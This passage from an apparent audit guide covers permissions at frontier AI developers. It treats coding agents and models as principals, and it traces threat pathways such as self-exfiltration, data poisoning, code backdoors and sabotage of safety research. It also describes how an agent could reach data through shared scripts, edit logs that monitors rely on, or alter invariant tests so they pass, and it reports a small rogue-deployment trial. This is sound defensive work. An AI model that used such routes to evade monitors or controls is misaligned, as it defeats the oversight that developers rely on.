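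A single scenario makes the number less surprising. A storage administrator may know that a large transfer triggers an alert, but only the security team knows where the alert goes. The engineer on duty knows whether she reads that channel at night, and a network administrator knows whether the engineer could cut the connection herself. Each of them can answer accurately without knowing whether the company would stop the transfer in time.

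Their answers become more useful when the auditor adds up the delays. In the earlier example, the weights need about 56 hours to leave the network. A monitor that runs once a day might take up to 24 hours to flag the transfer, which leaves at least 32 hours to stop it. If the alert arrives on a Friday evening and nobody reads the channel until Monday morning, about 60 hours later, the transfer finishes first, even though every component may have worked as designed.

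Auditors should also ask how staff decide what to investigate. Anthropic said it was more likely to investigate major observed problems than rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. This is a sensible use of staff time, but the safety argument for Opus 4 was weakest on rare failures. Anthropic had not evaluated how well its investigations would catch misaligned behaviour. It expected them to catch blatant cases, but not to catch subtle ones reliably.

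Bowman's team had already worked on misalignment safety cases for more than two years, including detailed exercises about hypothetical future models. He said having to establish exactly what security infrastructure existed changed the team's focus "quite dramatically". Despite this experience, the team had apparently not anticipated many of the constraints that mattered, which is a good reason to begin the interviews before drafting the argument.

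### Interviews, exports and logs

Interviews are the best source on purposes and habits, because only a person can explain why an account has access or admit that the team ignores a noisy alert. But people tend to describe the setup they intended. Ana, for example, was sincere when she told the auditor that her group could only read the file. Interviews are also unlikely to reveal a permission that nobody is tracking.

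A configuration export is a copy of a system's settings at one moment, such as every account in a group or every rule in a firewall. It covers all the accounts in that system, including forgotten ones, and auditors can compare it with last month's export. But it can't show whether anyone still needs the access it lists. It also omits access that a principal gets through other systems, so it is better evidence of nominal access than of effective access, which auditors have to test separately.

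Logs show what principals have done. They can reveal an account that nobody mentioned and that the export missed, or an agent's session that ended months ago. But they record only the access that somebody used. If an old group has had write access to a file for two years and never used it, the logs look the same as if the group had no access. Logs may also attribute an agent's actions to its user, and anyone who can edit or delete the logs can change the evidence.

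It therefore makes sense to begin with exports, use logs to find principals that the exports missed, and ask people only about what neither source shows. When the sources conflict, the auditor should keep the conflict in the entry until someone resolves it. Ana's mistaken belief matters because she may have given the same answer to the people writing the safety case.

Two sources can also give a rough estimate of how many principals both have missed. Suppose exports list 40 principals with write access to a dataset, logs show 25, and 20 appear in both. The auditor then knows of 45. If the two sources found principals independently, the estimated total would be 40 × 25 / 20, or 50, which suggests that about five remain unknown. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Independence is doubtful here because a forgotten account may be both missing from the export and inactive,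 in which case the true total would be higher. The estimate can therefore reveal that an inventory is incomplete but can't confirm that it is complete.

The finished inventory would be valuable to an attacker, or to an agent that would otherwise know little about the company's systems. It therefore needs to be listed as an asset itself, with a short list of readers that excludes general-purpose agents. The same reasoning applies to what outsiders may see. Anthropic, for example, withheld part of its description of two-party control from the public report, citing public safety.

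### What published catalogues leave out

Auditors can take some categories from the lists of security controls or principles that several organisations publish. These lists are good for finding whole areas that an inventory has missed, but most were written for other purposes, and all need additions.

Anthropic's 2025 account of its protections comes closest to describing a real frontier developer's set-up. It covers six ways an attacker might get in or take data out, and some of the company's more than 100 new controls. It focuses on theft of the weights and gives little detail about the wider security programme, which the company says also covers other intellectual property, customer data and cloud infrastructure. It considers only people and organisations as attackers, and leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope. An auditor would have to add training data and evaluation results as assets,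 and add the model itself as a principal that might misuse legitimate access.

RAND, a research organisation, has set out security levels for protecting model weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier developers are broadly at Security Level 3, which is meant to disrupt cybercrime syndicates and insider threats but not better-resourced attackers such as nation states. These levels specify which attackers defences should withstand, so two companies could reach the same level while letting quite different people and agents edit training data. Several sabotage pathways, including data poisoning and code backdoors, don't require stealing weights.

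The broadest catalogue is SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It includes controls for access enforcement, restrictions on who can make changes, event logging and preventing exfiltration, which match the inventory's categories well. But according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, its methods for managing risk to AI systems are similar to those for any other software. An auditor can use it as a reminder to ask who may change a configuration, but not to find out which configuration affects a developer's argument about sabotage.

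NIST is writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular technologies. In an outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) asks organisations to identify the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". An inventory of agents must also treat models as holders of access rights. The outline's two examples, however, are predicting when machinery will fail and screening job applicants. NIST planned to publish the volume on agents last, just after the one for AI developers, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's page, renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST, 2026) in October, still offered only the predictive AI outline, so the two volumes most relevant to a frontier developer are not yet available.

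Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is the most recent industry guidance on agents. The Forum, an industry body, calls it a preliminary overview. It organises practices by the layers of an agent, which are the model, its guardrails and architecture, the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools) and the tools. It also highlights delegation hierarchies, which determine how agents hand work to other agents and are worth adding to the inventory. Because the layers only describe how an agent is built, an auditor who wants to find everyone and everything that can write to a dataset has to start from the dataset. An administrator, an old script and a contractor may also have write access.

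The Frontier Model Forum treats agent security as a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers and users. A frontier developer has all three roles internally, and each team can easily assume that another has set an agent's limits. The inventory therefore has to name a responsible person for each kind of agent, just as it names an owner for each file.

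## Checking what an agent can actually reach

An agent's effective access can be much wider than the grants listed in an inventory, because rights in different systems combine in ways that no team planned. Auditors have to work out what these combinations allow and then check their findings against the running machines.

### Access that a list of grants misses

Nested groups are the simplest cause. If the data team belongs to a larger research group, Ana has all of that group's rights, although her name isn't on its list of members. Roles can pass on rights in the same way. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the access rules for AI agents that help to run a large cloud provider's network. In its sample policy, a "writer" role lists one function and inherits two more from a "reader" role.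 Adding a function to the reader role therefore gives it to every writer too. Changes to these rules take effect less than 30 seconds after approval, so even yesterday's export may be out of date.

Stored credentials can also give access that doesn't appear in access lists. If a script that queries a database overnight contains the database password, anyone who can read the script can log in to the database, but the database's access list shows only the script's service account. Auditors should treat permission to read a file that contains credentials as permission to use them.

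Access through programs that act for other people is harder to spot. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could write to the directory where it was installed because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

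Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own special licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The code for writing output was correct when programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when someone later gave the compiler the right to write to that directory. A reviewer who looked only at the code or only at the new right could easily have missed the problem. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and an ordinary user would have none for the billing file.

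A coding agent can be a confused deputy too, because it acts with its user's rights while reading documents that other people wrote. A nightly job can also be one if people with fewer rights can influence what it does.

### Following the arrows

Auditors can find such combinations by drawing a graph in which each principal or resource is a node, and an arrow from *x* to *y* means that whoever controls *x* can change *y* or act as *y*. Group membership creates an arrow, and so does write access to a script that another account runs. Permission to read an ordinary dataset doesn't, because reading data doesn't give control of it. Auditors therefore need a separate search for read access. They can combine it with a search of network routes to find agents that can both read sensitive material and send it outside.

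In the invented example below, Ana's coding agent runs under her account. The research group has 400 members, and its shared directory holds scripts for a nightly job.

| From | To | Reason for the arrow | Where auditors find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's account, including her agent | Data team | Ana is a member | Group export |
| Data team | Research group | An administrator added the whole team | Group export |
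| Research group | Shared directory | Members can edit the scripts | File permissions |
| Shared directory | Job account | The account runs these scripts every night | Job scheduler |
| Job account | Training dataset | The job writes cleaned data | Storage policy |
| Job account | Evaluation results | The job also publishes scores | Storage policy |

The search begins with a set *R*₀ that contains only Ana's account. In each round, auditors add every node that an arrow connects to a node already in the set:

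*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {*y* : *x* → *y* for some *x* in *R*ₖ}.

They stop when a round adds nothing. In the example, five rounds add the data team, the research group, the directory, the job account, and finally both the dataset and the evaluation results. Ana's agent can therefore change both, although neither storage policy gives Ana write access. If the two resources matter to different threat pathways, a single directory affects more than one pathway.

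This would probably surprise the dataset's owner, because the job account is the only authorised writer and a reviewer who checked the storage policy would find nothing wrong with it. The other settings also look reasonable to the people who manage them, since researchers need somewhere to share scripts and the job needs to write its output. A reviewer can find the problem only by examining the group export, file permissions, scheduler and storage policy together.

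Auditors can also search backwards, from a sensitive resource to everyone who can affect it. Starting from the dataset, they would find the job account, the directory and then all 400 members of the research group, along with any agents that run under their accounts. This method suits an inventory with one record per resource, because auditors can enter the results directly in the record's list of principals.

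Under two-party control, an action might require approval from both Ana and Ben, so neither account alone has an arrow to it. Auditors add the action to the set of things the agent can reach only when both accounts are already in that set. An agent that can use both accounts could give both approvals itself, and a search that treats every approval as an absolute barrier could miss this.

The graph can also overstate access. Suppose the job account refuses to run any script that doesn't match an approved copy. Members of the research group can still edit the directory, but their edits no longer control the job, so the graph should not have an arrow from the directory to the job account. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argued that earlier analysts had considered only the arrangement of rights in such a graph, and had therefore "proven" that some systems could not enforce policies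 such as revoking access. So auditors should investigate a path before concluding that it gives access. A missing arrow is a more serious error than an arrow that doesn't work in practice, because it can make an unsafe arrangement look safe rather than just waste the auditors' time.

Rules designed for agents shorten some paths, but the search is still necessary. Malik and colleagues calculate an agent's direct access as the intersection *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *C*, where *U* is what its user may do, *A* what the agent's role allows and *C* what the current task allows. Ana's agent has no separate role or task limit, so its direct access is *U*. In the cloud provider's system, agents can't write to the core platform or to network devices. They pass such work to "playbooks", which are fixed, reviewed workflows with limited write permissions. The design is sensible, but a playbook still gives the agent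 a path to something that can make changes, so auditors need to know which details of the request the agent can choose.

Malik and colleagues report that there were no unauthorised writes in eight months and that the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. These are the operator's own figures, and a count of unauthorised writes leaves out any write that the rules permitted by mistake. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules, which apply to one agent at a time, don't fully address cases where one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

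### Why no program can settle every future case

The search covers only rights that exist today. A developer might also want to promise that no sequence of future actions could ever give an agent write access to the dataset. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible access system, whether such a promise is true.

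"Protection in Operating Systems" represents access as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell holds the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table when certain rights are already present. For example, a command might check that Ana owns a file and then enter "read" in Ben's cell for it. Commands can also remove rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects. An arrangement is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that lacked it.

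The proof shows that a table of this kind can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape for memory. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the next subject, while rights stand for the symbols on the tape and the state of the machine. The commands spread a certain right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A general test for safety would therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved no algorithm can do.

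A snapshot avoids this problem because its graph is finite. The machine in the proof, by contrast, may need unlimited tape, so its table may keep gaining subjects, and there may be infinitely many future arrangements to examine. The graph in the example has seven nodes and can't have more than 42 arrows between different nodes. A search of *n* nodes can find new ones in at most *n* − 1 rounds, so it always finishes and gives the auditors an answer.

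Auditors can make a snapshot cover some future changes by treating the power to grant access as an arrow. If Ben can add members to the research group, he gets an arrow to that group even if he isn't a member. This pessimistically assumes that he will use the power, but it covers changes that existing principals could make to existing resources. It doesn't cover accounts created later, so auditors have to repeat the search.

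A snapshot can also miss access that lasted only a moment. Harrison and colleagues described a command that lets one user read a file through another user's rights by granting the right to read and then immediately removing it. The permissions table looks the same before and after, but the user may have read the file in between. Auditors need logs of temporary grants as well as a copy of the current settings.

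A file's owner can always give access away, so a literal test would call almost every useful system unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested removing "reliable" subjects, those trusted not to pass on the right, from the table before running the test. If Ana is reliable, an auditor might remove her account, but this would also remove her agent, which uses the same account. To trust Ana without trusting her agent, the auditor has to represent them as separate subjects, even if the operating system doesn't.

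Some access systems can still be analyzed despite the theorem. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admitted that such systems aren't very realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a proof about how hard this restricted problem is. Security is also decidable for systems that can't create new subjects or objects, but a general method would probably take exponential time in the worst case. Jones, Lipton and Snyder got a better result, also in 1976. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, they described a specific system for which an algorithm could decide security in time proportional to the system's size. A developer that wants strong guarantees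 about the future therefore has a reason to keep its rules for granting access simple.

### What automated policy checkers can prove

Cloud companies routinely answer narrower versions of some of these questions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Zelkova, a tool that analyses the policies controlling access to its customers' resources. According to All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019), Zelkova translates a policy into mathematical formulas. It then uses programs called SMT solvers to prove or disprove statements about them, including statements about dates, text patterns and internet addresses.

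This allows Zelkova to cover every possible request without trying the requests one at a time. To check whether a new policy is more permissive than an old one, for example, a solver can look for a request *q* that satisfies

New(*q*) and not Old(*q*).

A check can compare a proposed permissions policy with the current one by searching for a request that only the new policy would permit. It either finds such a request, which is an example of the access the change would add, or proves that the change would add none. This would be useful when someone is hurrying to fix a failed job. AWS offers customers a tool for checking access to stored data before they deploy a change in permissions.

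The problem is still difficult in theory. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues place it in the same hard complexity class as safety in systems that can't create anything new. But Zelkova analyzes what given policies permit, so it doesn't have to predict every future change to them.

A proof's usefulness also depends on exactly which property the tool checks. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, explain that one of Zelkova's conditions for calling a policy "public" is that it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. This is a reasonable way to find data that a customer has accidentally exposed. For model weights, however, access from a single outside address could be enough for a theft, so the auditor would need to check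 whether the policy admits any address outside an approved list.

In the directory example, a policy checker could correctly prove that only the job account can write to the training dataset, but Ana's agent could still change the data because the fault is in the relationship between the storage policy, the scheduler and the shared directory. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning* notes that, in AWS, checks for privilege escalation (gaining more rights than one should have) often have to analyse relationships between resources in different services. It also warns that tools which rely on rough rules about a policy's wording can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Auditors can use a policy checker to confirm individual arrows, but they still need the graph to see how the arrows connect.

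### Testing that something is impossible

A claim such as "no agent can change this dataset" is hard to test because even many failed attempts don't rule out one that would succeed. Auditors can start with configuration checks, which search exported settings for forbidden paths. These checks cover every account in the export, but they are reliable only if the auditors have found every link that grants access and the machines enforce the settings as written.

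To check that second assumption, the tester uses a test account to try to change a harmless marker file that has the same protections as the real dataset. The account should have the same group memberships as the agent, and the test should run on the same kind of machine and through the same program. A new account with no old memberships or stored credentials might fail for reasons that wouldn't stop Ana's agent. The tester should also try the same change from an account that does have permission. If that fails too, the storage system may be offline, and the first failure isn't evidence that the control works.

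Testing a sample of accounts can miss old permissions. Suppose 12 of the 400 people in the research group still have direct write access to the dataset from a finished project. If a tester picks 20 accounts at random, there is about a 54 percent chance of missing all 12. It is better to search the settings for all 400 accounts and use live attempts to check that the settings work.

Having an agent attempt to bypass controls can test detection as well as prevention. Anthropic's pilot report describes an informal, very small trial with a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The model could not accomplish much towards setting up a rogue deployment without triggering the company's security tools. This is encouraging, but such a small trial gives little information about more capable models or about routes this model didn't try.

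Permissions change, so a developer also needs tests that run repeatedly. Anthropic reported using invariant tests in both its pilot and its Opus 4.6 report. An invariant is a condition that should always hold, such as a rule that two machines can't exchange network traffic. Where appropriate, Anthropic automatically checks that new infrastructure code hasn't broken such a rule. A useful invariant for the directory example would be

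*W*(*s*) ⊆ *P*(*s*),

where *s* is a privileged account, *W*(*s*) is everyone who can change something that *s* runs, and *P*(*s*) is everyone with approval to control *s*. If only two engineers have approval to control the job account, the test fails at once, because *W*(*s*) contains 400 people. An auditor can apply the same rule to other privileged accounts without having to guess which dataset someone might alter.

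The test should run on a schedule as well as when engineers submit new infrastructure code, because otherwise it may not run when an administrator changes a group by hand. The developer should also restrict who can edit the test or its list of approved people, since an agent that could change either might make the test pass despite a real fault.

A passed test shows that a particular route was closed to the tested accounts at the time of the test. A nightly test of whether Ana's account can write directly to the dataset will pass every time, even though her agent can still change the data through the shared directory. A pass also doesn't show that anyone would notice an attempt by another route. The safety case should therefore state exactly what was tested, rather than present a list of passes as proof that access is impossible.

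### What testers found in two agent products

Outside testing can expose assumptions that a product's own developers share. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) reported on authorised security tests their IBM team ran on two products in 2025. One product helped developers find and fix bugs, and the other let users build their own agents. Both allowed agents to run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and connections to outside networks.

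The developers had taken some security precautions. The bug-fixing product had a list of permitted commands, and its team relied on cloud infrastructure that had previously hosted other applications. But the existing monitoring was designed to detect unusual behaviour from conventional software, and it didn't flag the agent's malicious actions because they came from a trusted internal service. An auditor might have made the same mistake by reusing an old security assessment of the infrastructure, even though the agent could now write and run new code on it.

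Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, and neither was a frontier developer's internal research system. The study is stronger evidence that company review processes can miss basic access faults. Among other measures, it recommends running agents under service accounts with few rights and allowing outside connections only to approved destinations, both of which would remove arrows from the graph.

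Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in February 2026. Its permission rules apply at several levels, and the order of priority between levels is complex. They warn that users may weaken the protections or write a policy that differs from what they intended, and that an audit may not catch the error. A configuration check can compare a policy with a stated rule, but somebody has to ask the user what the policy was supposed to do.

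### When approval becomes a habit

The team behind the bug-fixing product told the testers that a user who tagged an issue for the agent was consenting to all of its actions. Eykholt and colleagues concluded that user approval was not a reliable security boundary, partly because a person may not understand what an agent will do next. Approval is even weaker if users have turned off the prompts that request it.

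Anthropic admitted in its pilot report that a majority of its Claude Code users automatically approved code changes and some code execution, "including with elevated two-party-control permissions", and that this undermined human review in these cases. An auditor who looked only at Claude Code's default settings would have recorded human review as working.

The mention of two-party control is the most worrying detail. A colleague may have considered Ana's request carefully before approving her access to a sensitive resource, but if Ana then lets her agent act without asking, nobody checks each action beforehand. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report still describes automatic approval as common, but it no longer mentions elevated permissions. It doesn't say whether automatic approval with elevated permissions had stopped.

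Automatically approving an agent's edits can also let it run code. Anthropic noted that Claude Code could do this by changing files that a code editor runs automatically. A user might allow edits because they seem safer than commands, without realising that some files will run as soon as the agent saves them. This is the same pattern as the shared directory, but on one person's computer. Auditors should draw an arrow wherever an agent can edit something that another program will run.

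An engineer can easily get into the habit of approving requests without reading them carefully. Suppose she gets 40 approval requests on each of 230 working days, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. She would answer 9,200 requests a year, and about one would be harmful. Reading every request carefully would take a great deal of time and almost always end in approval. Telling her to be more careful is unlikely to work for long.

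Auditors can measure how much a safety case depends on such prompts by running the search twice, once with the prompt blocking the arrow and once with the agent free to follow it. If the agent can reach the training dataset only in the second version, the dataset's protection depends on somebody reading the prompt. The auditor should then check the logs for how often users refuse requests and how quickly they approve them. If they approve nearly everything within two seconds, the second version is the more realistic description of what the agent can reach.

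## Tracing one permissions fault through several pathways

To learn how much a permissions fault matters, auditors have to find every argument in the safety case that depends on the fault being absent. Bowman didn't say which pathways his file-permissions issue affected, so this section uses the invented shared directory as its example. The privileged job account runs the directory's scripts every night, and 400 people and their agents can edit them.

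Because the job writes both evaluation results and training data, someone who edits a script can tamper with an experiment or poison a dataset. The scripts also run under a privileged account without code review, so a weakness hidden in one could be a backdoor for a later model. Anyone who controls the scripts can read whatever the job account can read, and could leak it. If the job account can edit its own log, they can also alter the record that investigators would use to decide whether anything had happened.

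### A matrix of pathways and safeguards

The matrix below is invented and covers five of the nine pathways. "Yes" means the safeguard is part of the safety case's argument about that pathway. The monitors in the first three rows use the job log to identify what changed overnight.

| Pathway | Only two engineers control the job account | Monitoring | Accurate job log | No outside connections | Two-party control |
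|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Yes | Comparison with earlier scores | Yes | – | – |
| Code backdoors | Yes | Weekly scan of scripts | Yes | – | – |
| Data poisoning | Yes | Spot checks of new data | Yes | – | – |
| Leaks | Yes | Alerts on unusual traffic | Yes | Yes | – |
| Self-exfiltration | – | Alerts on outgoing bandwidth | – | Yes | Yes |
| *What the audit found* | *False: 400 people can* | *Works* | *Unclear who can edit it* | *Works* | *Works* |

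When a safety case covers the pathways one at a time, each row of the table shows at least three safeguards. The problem is visible only when the rows are compared, because the four entries in the first column are all the same false claim.

Anthropic's pilot report would produce similar columns. It counts automated monitoring among the safeguards on five of its nine pathways, and it lists the same three kinds of monitoring for targeted sabotage and code backdoors. Its argument about data poisoning addresses the risk of a malicious system prompt by referring back to the mitigating factors for earlier pathways. Reusing safeguards is fine, since no company can build separate monitors for every pathway. But the report's summary table has one row per pathway and a broad column for "monitoring and related safeguards", so a reader who wants to know what depends on a particular monitor has to look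 through the separate arguments.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns engineers that tabulating possible failures is futile if it becomes a matter of completing forms. Auditors who copied each "Yes" from the safety case without testing it would have recorded the matrix's first column as sound.

### What engineers mean by a common cause

Reliability engineers know this problem from nuclear power stations, which have duplicate pumps and valves so that one can break without causing an accident. But the duplicates don't help much if a technician fills both pumps with the wrong oil.

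The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a four-stage method for dealing with such common-cause failures in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), and the International Atomic Energy Agency later adopted the method. Analysts model how the system can fail, identify groups of components that might fail together, estimate how often that happens, and recalculate the risk. To find the groups, NRC analysts usually look for components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For permissions, auditors could look for controls that depend on the same group membership, administrator, policy template or login system.

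Both organisations reserve the term "common-cause failure" for shared causes that the model doesn't represent explicitly. By this definition, the directory stopped being a common-cause failure when the auditor drew it on the graph, because the calculation then included it as an ordinary event. Auditors should therefore represent the shared dependencies they know about and also make some allowance for those they haven't found.

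### Minimal cut sets

A fault tree represents known dependencies by working back from an unwanted outcome to the events that could produce it. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that the output of an OR gate occurs if any one of its inputs occurs, while the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

For tampering with evaluation results, let *D* be the directory fault, *B*₁ any other failure of the access barrier (such as a stolen credential), and *M*₁ a miss by the monitor. An attempt succeeds if

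(*D* or *B*₁) and *M*₁.

This is the same as

(*D* and *M*₁) or (*B*₁ and *M*₁).

A cut set is a combination of events that is enough to produce the outcome, and it is minimal if no event can be left out. The minimal cut sets here are {*D*, *M*₁} and {*B*₁, *M*₁}. The set {*D*, *B*₁, *M*₁} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because either *D* or *B*₁ could be left out.

Backdoors and data poisoning have the same structure, with their own *B*₂, *M*₂, *B*₃ and *M*₃. The directory fault *D* is the same event in all three. For attempts on all three pathways to succeed, the minimal cut sets are

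{*B*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃, *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃} and {*D*, *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃}.

The directory fault reduces the number of other failures needed from six to three, all of them monitoring misses. If the fault also lets someone falsify the job log, and the monitors fail as a result, the fault alone is enough. {*D*} then replaces {*D*, *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃} as a minimal cut set, which makes the fault what engineers call a single point of failure.

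In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against fault trees when analysing the use of coding agents inside a generic frontier developer. They argue that fault trees trace accidents to the failure of individual parts, and so miss hazards that arise from interactions when no part has failed. The directory is an example of such a hazard, because each of its settings did what somebody intended. A fault tree can include it only because auditors had already searched the graph. Fault trees are therefore a poor way to find faults like this one, though they are still useful for working out the consequences.

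### The beta-factor model

Engineers also need an allowance for shared causes that they can't name. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which a literature review by Punnekkat and co-authors describes as the de facto choice because the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. The model uses one number, β, for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If *Q* is the total probability that a component fails, then

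*Q*(common) = β*Q* and *Q*(independent) = (1 − β)*Q*.

When an accident requires three such components to fail, its probability is approximately

β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]³.

Suppose three barriers each fail 5 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together 0.0125 percent of the time. With β at 10 percent, the figure is about 0.51 percent, or 41 times as high. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which covers common-cause failures. The version in PTC's software documentation page *Beta Factor Model* omits multiple independent failures.

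In the model, a common cause disables every component in the group, but a permissions fault often affects components unevenly. The directory fault removes the access barrier on three pathways, removes part of the protection against leaks and does not affect the weights. There is also no good data for estimating β. Engineers can estimate it for pumps from records of past failures, but nobody has published comparable records of access controls at AI developers. Carlucci and colleagues rejected quantitative modelling of loss of control partly because there had been no catastrophic events to count. A developer could still try several values of β to see whether the safety case's conclusion holds.

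### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Take the pathways of targeted sabotage, code backdoors and data poisoning. On each one the access barrier fails 5 percent of the time, and monitoring misses 20 percent of the attempts that get past it. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01.

A fault like the directory removes the barrier from all three pathways and leaves only the monitors, so the probability rises to 20 percent. Suppose the auditors haven't yet searched for such a fault and think there is a 10 percent chance that one exists. The average probability for each pathway is then

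0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029.

The probability that an attempt succeeds on all three pathways is

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.20³ ≈ 0.0008.

If three pathways were independent and each had a 2.9 percent chance of success, the probability that all three succeed would be 0.029³, or about 0.000024. The shared fault makes that outcome roughly 33 times as likely.

| Invented case | One given pathway | At least one of three | All three |
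|---|---|---|---|
| No shared fault | 1% | 3.0% | 0.0001% |
| Independent pathways at 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 0.0024% |
| 10% chance of a fault that removes the barriers | 2.9% | 7.6% | 0.08% |
| 10% chance of a fault that also disables monitoring | 10.9% | 12.7% | 10% |

Treating the pathways as independent can overstate the risk. At the same average of 2.9 percent, the shared fault makes at least one success slightly less likely than it would be if the pathways were independent, because successes tend to occur together. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, using 1 percent when the average is 2.9 percent is the more serious mistake. The triple figure matters when pathways support each other, as they would if altered evaluation results concealed a poisoned dataset.

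Auditors can also learn a lot from one failure. The barrier on a given pathway fails with a total probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent, and the shared fault accounts for 69 percent of those failures. If auditors discover one successful attempt, there is therefore a 69 percent chance that the shared fault exists, and the chance that an attempt on another pathway would succeed rises from 2.9 to about 14 percent. Similarly, NRC analysts adjust the probability of a common-cause failure when they learn of a deficiency that could have affected all the redundant components in a system. The NRC also acknowledges in its guidance that uncertainties in these models can overstate the risk, so auditors should check whether the fault extends to the other pathways before they rely on the higher figure.

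The table is based on three assumptions: there is one attempt on each pathway, barrier failures are unrelated except through the shared fault, and each monitor misses attempts independently of the others. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If a common cause made the monitors always miss together, the chance of all three attempts succeeding would be about 2 percent instead of 0.08 percent. The average for each pathway would still be 2.9 percent, so an auditor who looked only at single-pathway risks would see no difference.

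A fault that also disables monitoring has a much larger effect. If the fault exists, every attempt succeeds, so the chance of three successes is almost exactly the chance that the fault exists. In the directory example, this could happen if the job account can edit the log that the monitors use.

The 20 percent miss rate should also measure how often the monitor misses an attempt made through the shared directory, because, as NASA explains in its handbook, the probability of each event in a sequence depends on the events before it. A developer may have tested the monitor on agents that visibly break a rule, and the monitor may do worse when the change is made through an authorised account during a routine job. All the figures assume that the model makes an attempt. A good argument that it is unlikely to try would lower every number in the table, but the pathways still wouldn't be independent.

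### Microsoft's storage token

An incident at Microsoft shows how one grant can combine several kinds of access. In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found a link in a public code repository run by Microsoft's AI research division. The link was meant to let readers download image-recognition models. It contained a shared access signature token, which gives its holder access to stored data. Whoever creates a token decides which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires.

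According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, this token covered the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, and gave full control instead of read-only access. That data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Anyone with the link could have deleted or overwritten files, including the models. The models were stored in a format that can run code when loaded, so a tampered model could have compromised the computers of people who loaded it.

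In a frontier developer's matrix, the token would appear in several rows, most of which a reviewer would miss by treating it only as a way to share files. Read access is relevant to leaks, and the passwords might have opened other systems. Write access is relevant to code backdoors, and to data poisoning if the account also held training data.

The storage account was set to private, so inspecting its settings would have given Microsoft little warning. The type of token involved is created on the user's computer, and Wiz explains that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps no record of its creation, so an export of the account's permissions would have omitted it. The token first appeared in the repository in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after that date, someone changed the expiry to 2051. Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it, when it had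 been public for almost three years.

Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the token was overly permissive and had exposed the backups. It reported that no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk. Its scanner had detected this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive, and the company didn't act on it. A monitor's detection rate alone can't reveal this kind of failure.

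Neither company reported any misuse of the token, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the logs would have shown it. Wiz says that Azure keeps basic storage metrics for up to 93 days by default, less than a tenth of the time the token was public, and that detailed logging has to be turned on separately for each storage account. Neither company says in its report of the incident whether Microsoft had turned on detailed logging.

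Microsoft has had a similar problem elsewhere. Trend Micro, another security company, described research from 2023 in which overly permissive tokens could have let attackers replace releases of Microsoft's PC Manager software. Both security companies have a commercial reason to publicise such findings, but Microsoft fixed both problems. Neither case involved a model acting on its own. They show that a single token can undermine several safeguards at once, but not how often this happens at frontier developers.

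Repairing a shared permission can also cause trouble. To cancel this type of token, an administrator has to replace the key that signed it, which cancels every other token signed with that key. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. That wouldn't prevent someone from carelessly issuing another token, but it would limit the damage to files that were meant to be public.

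### A fault confined to leaks

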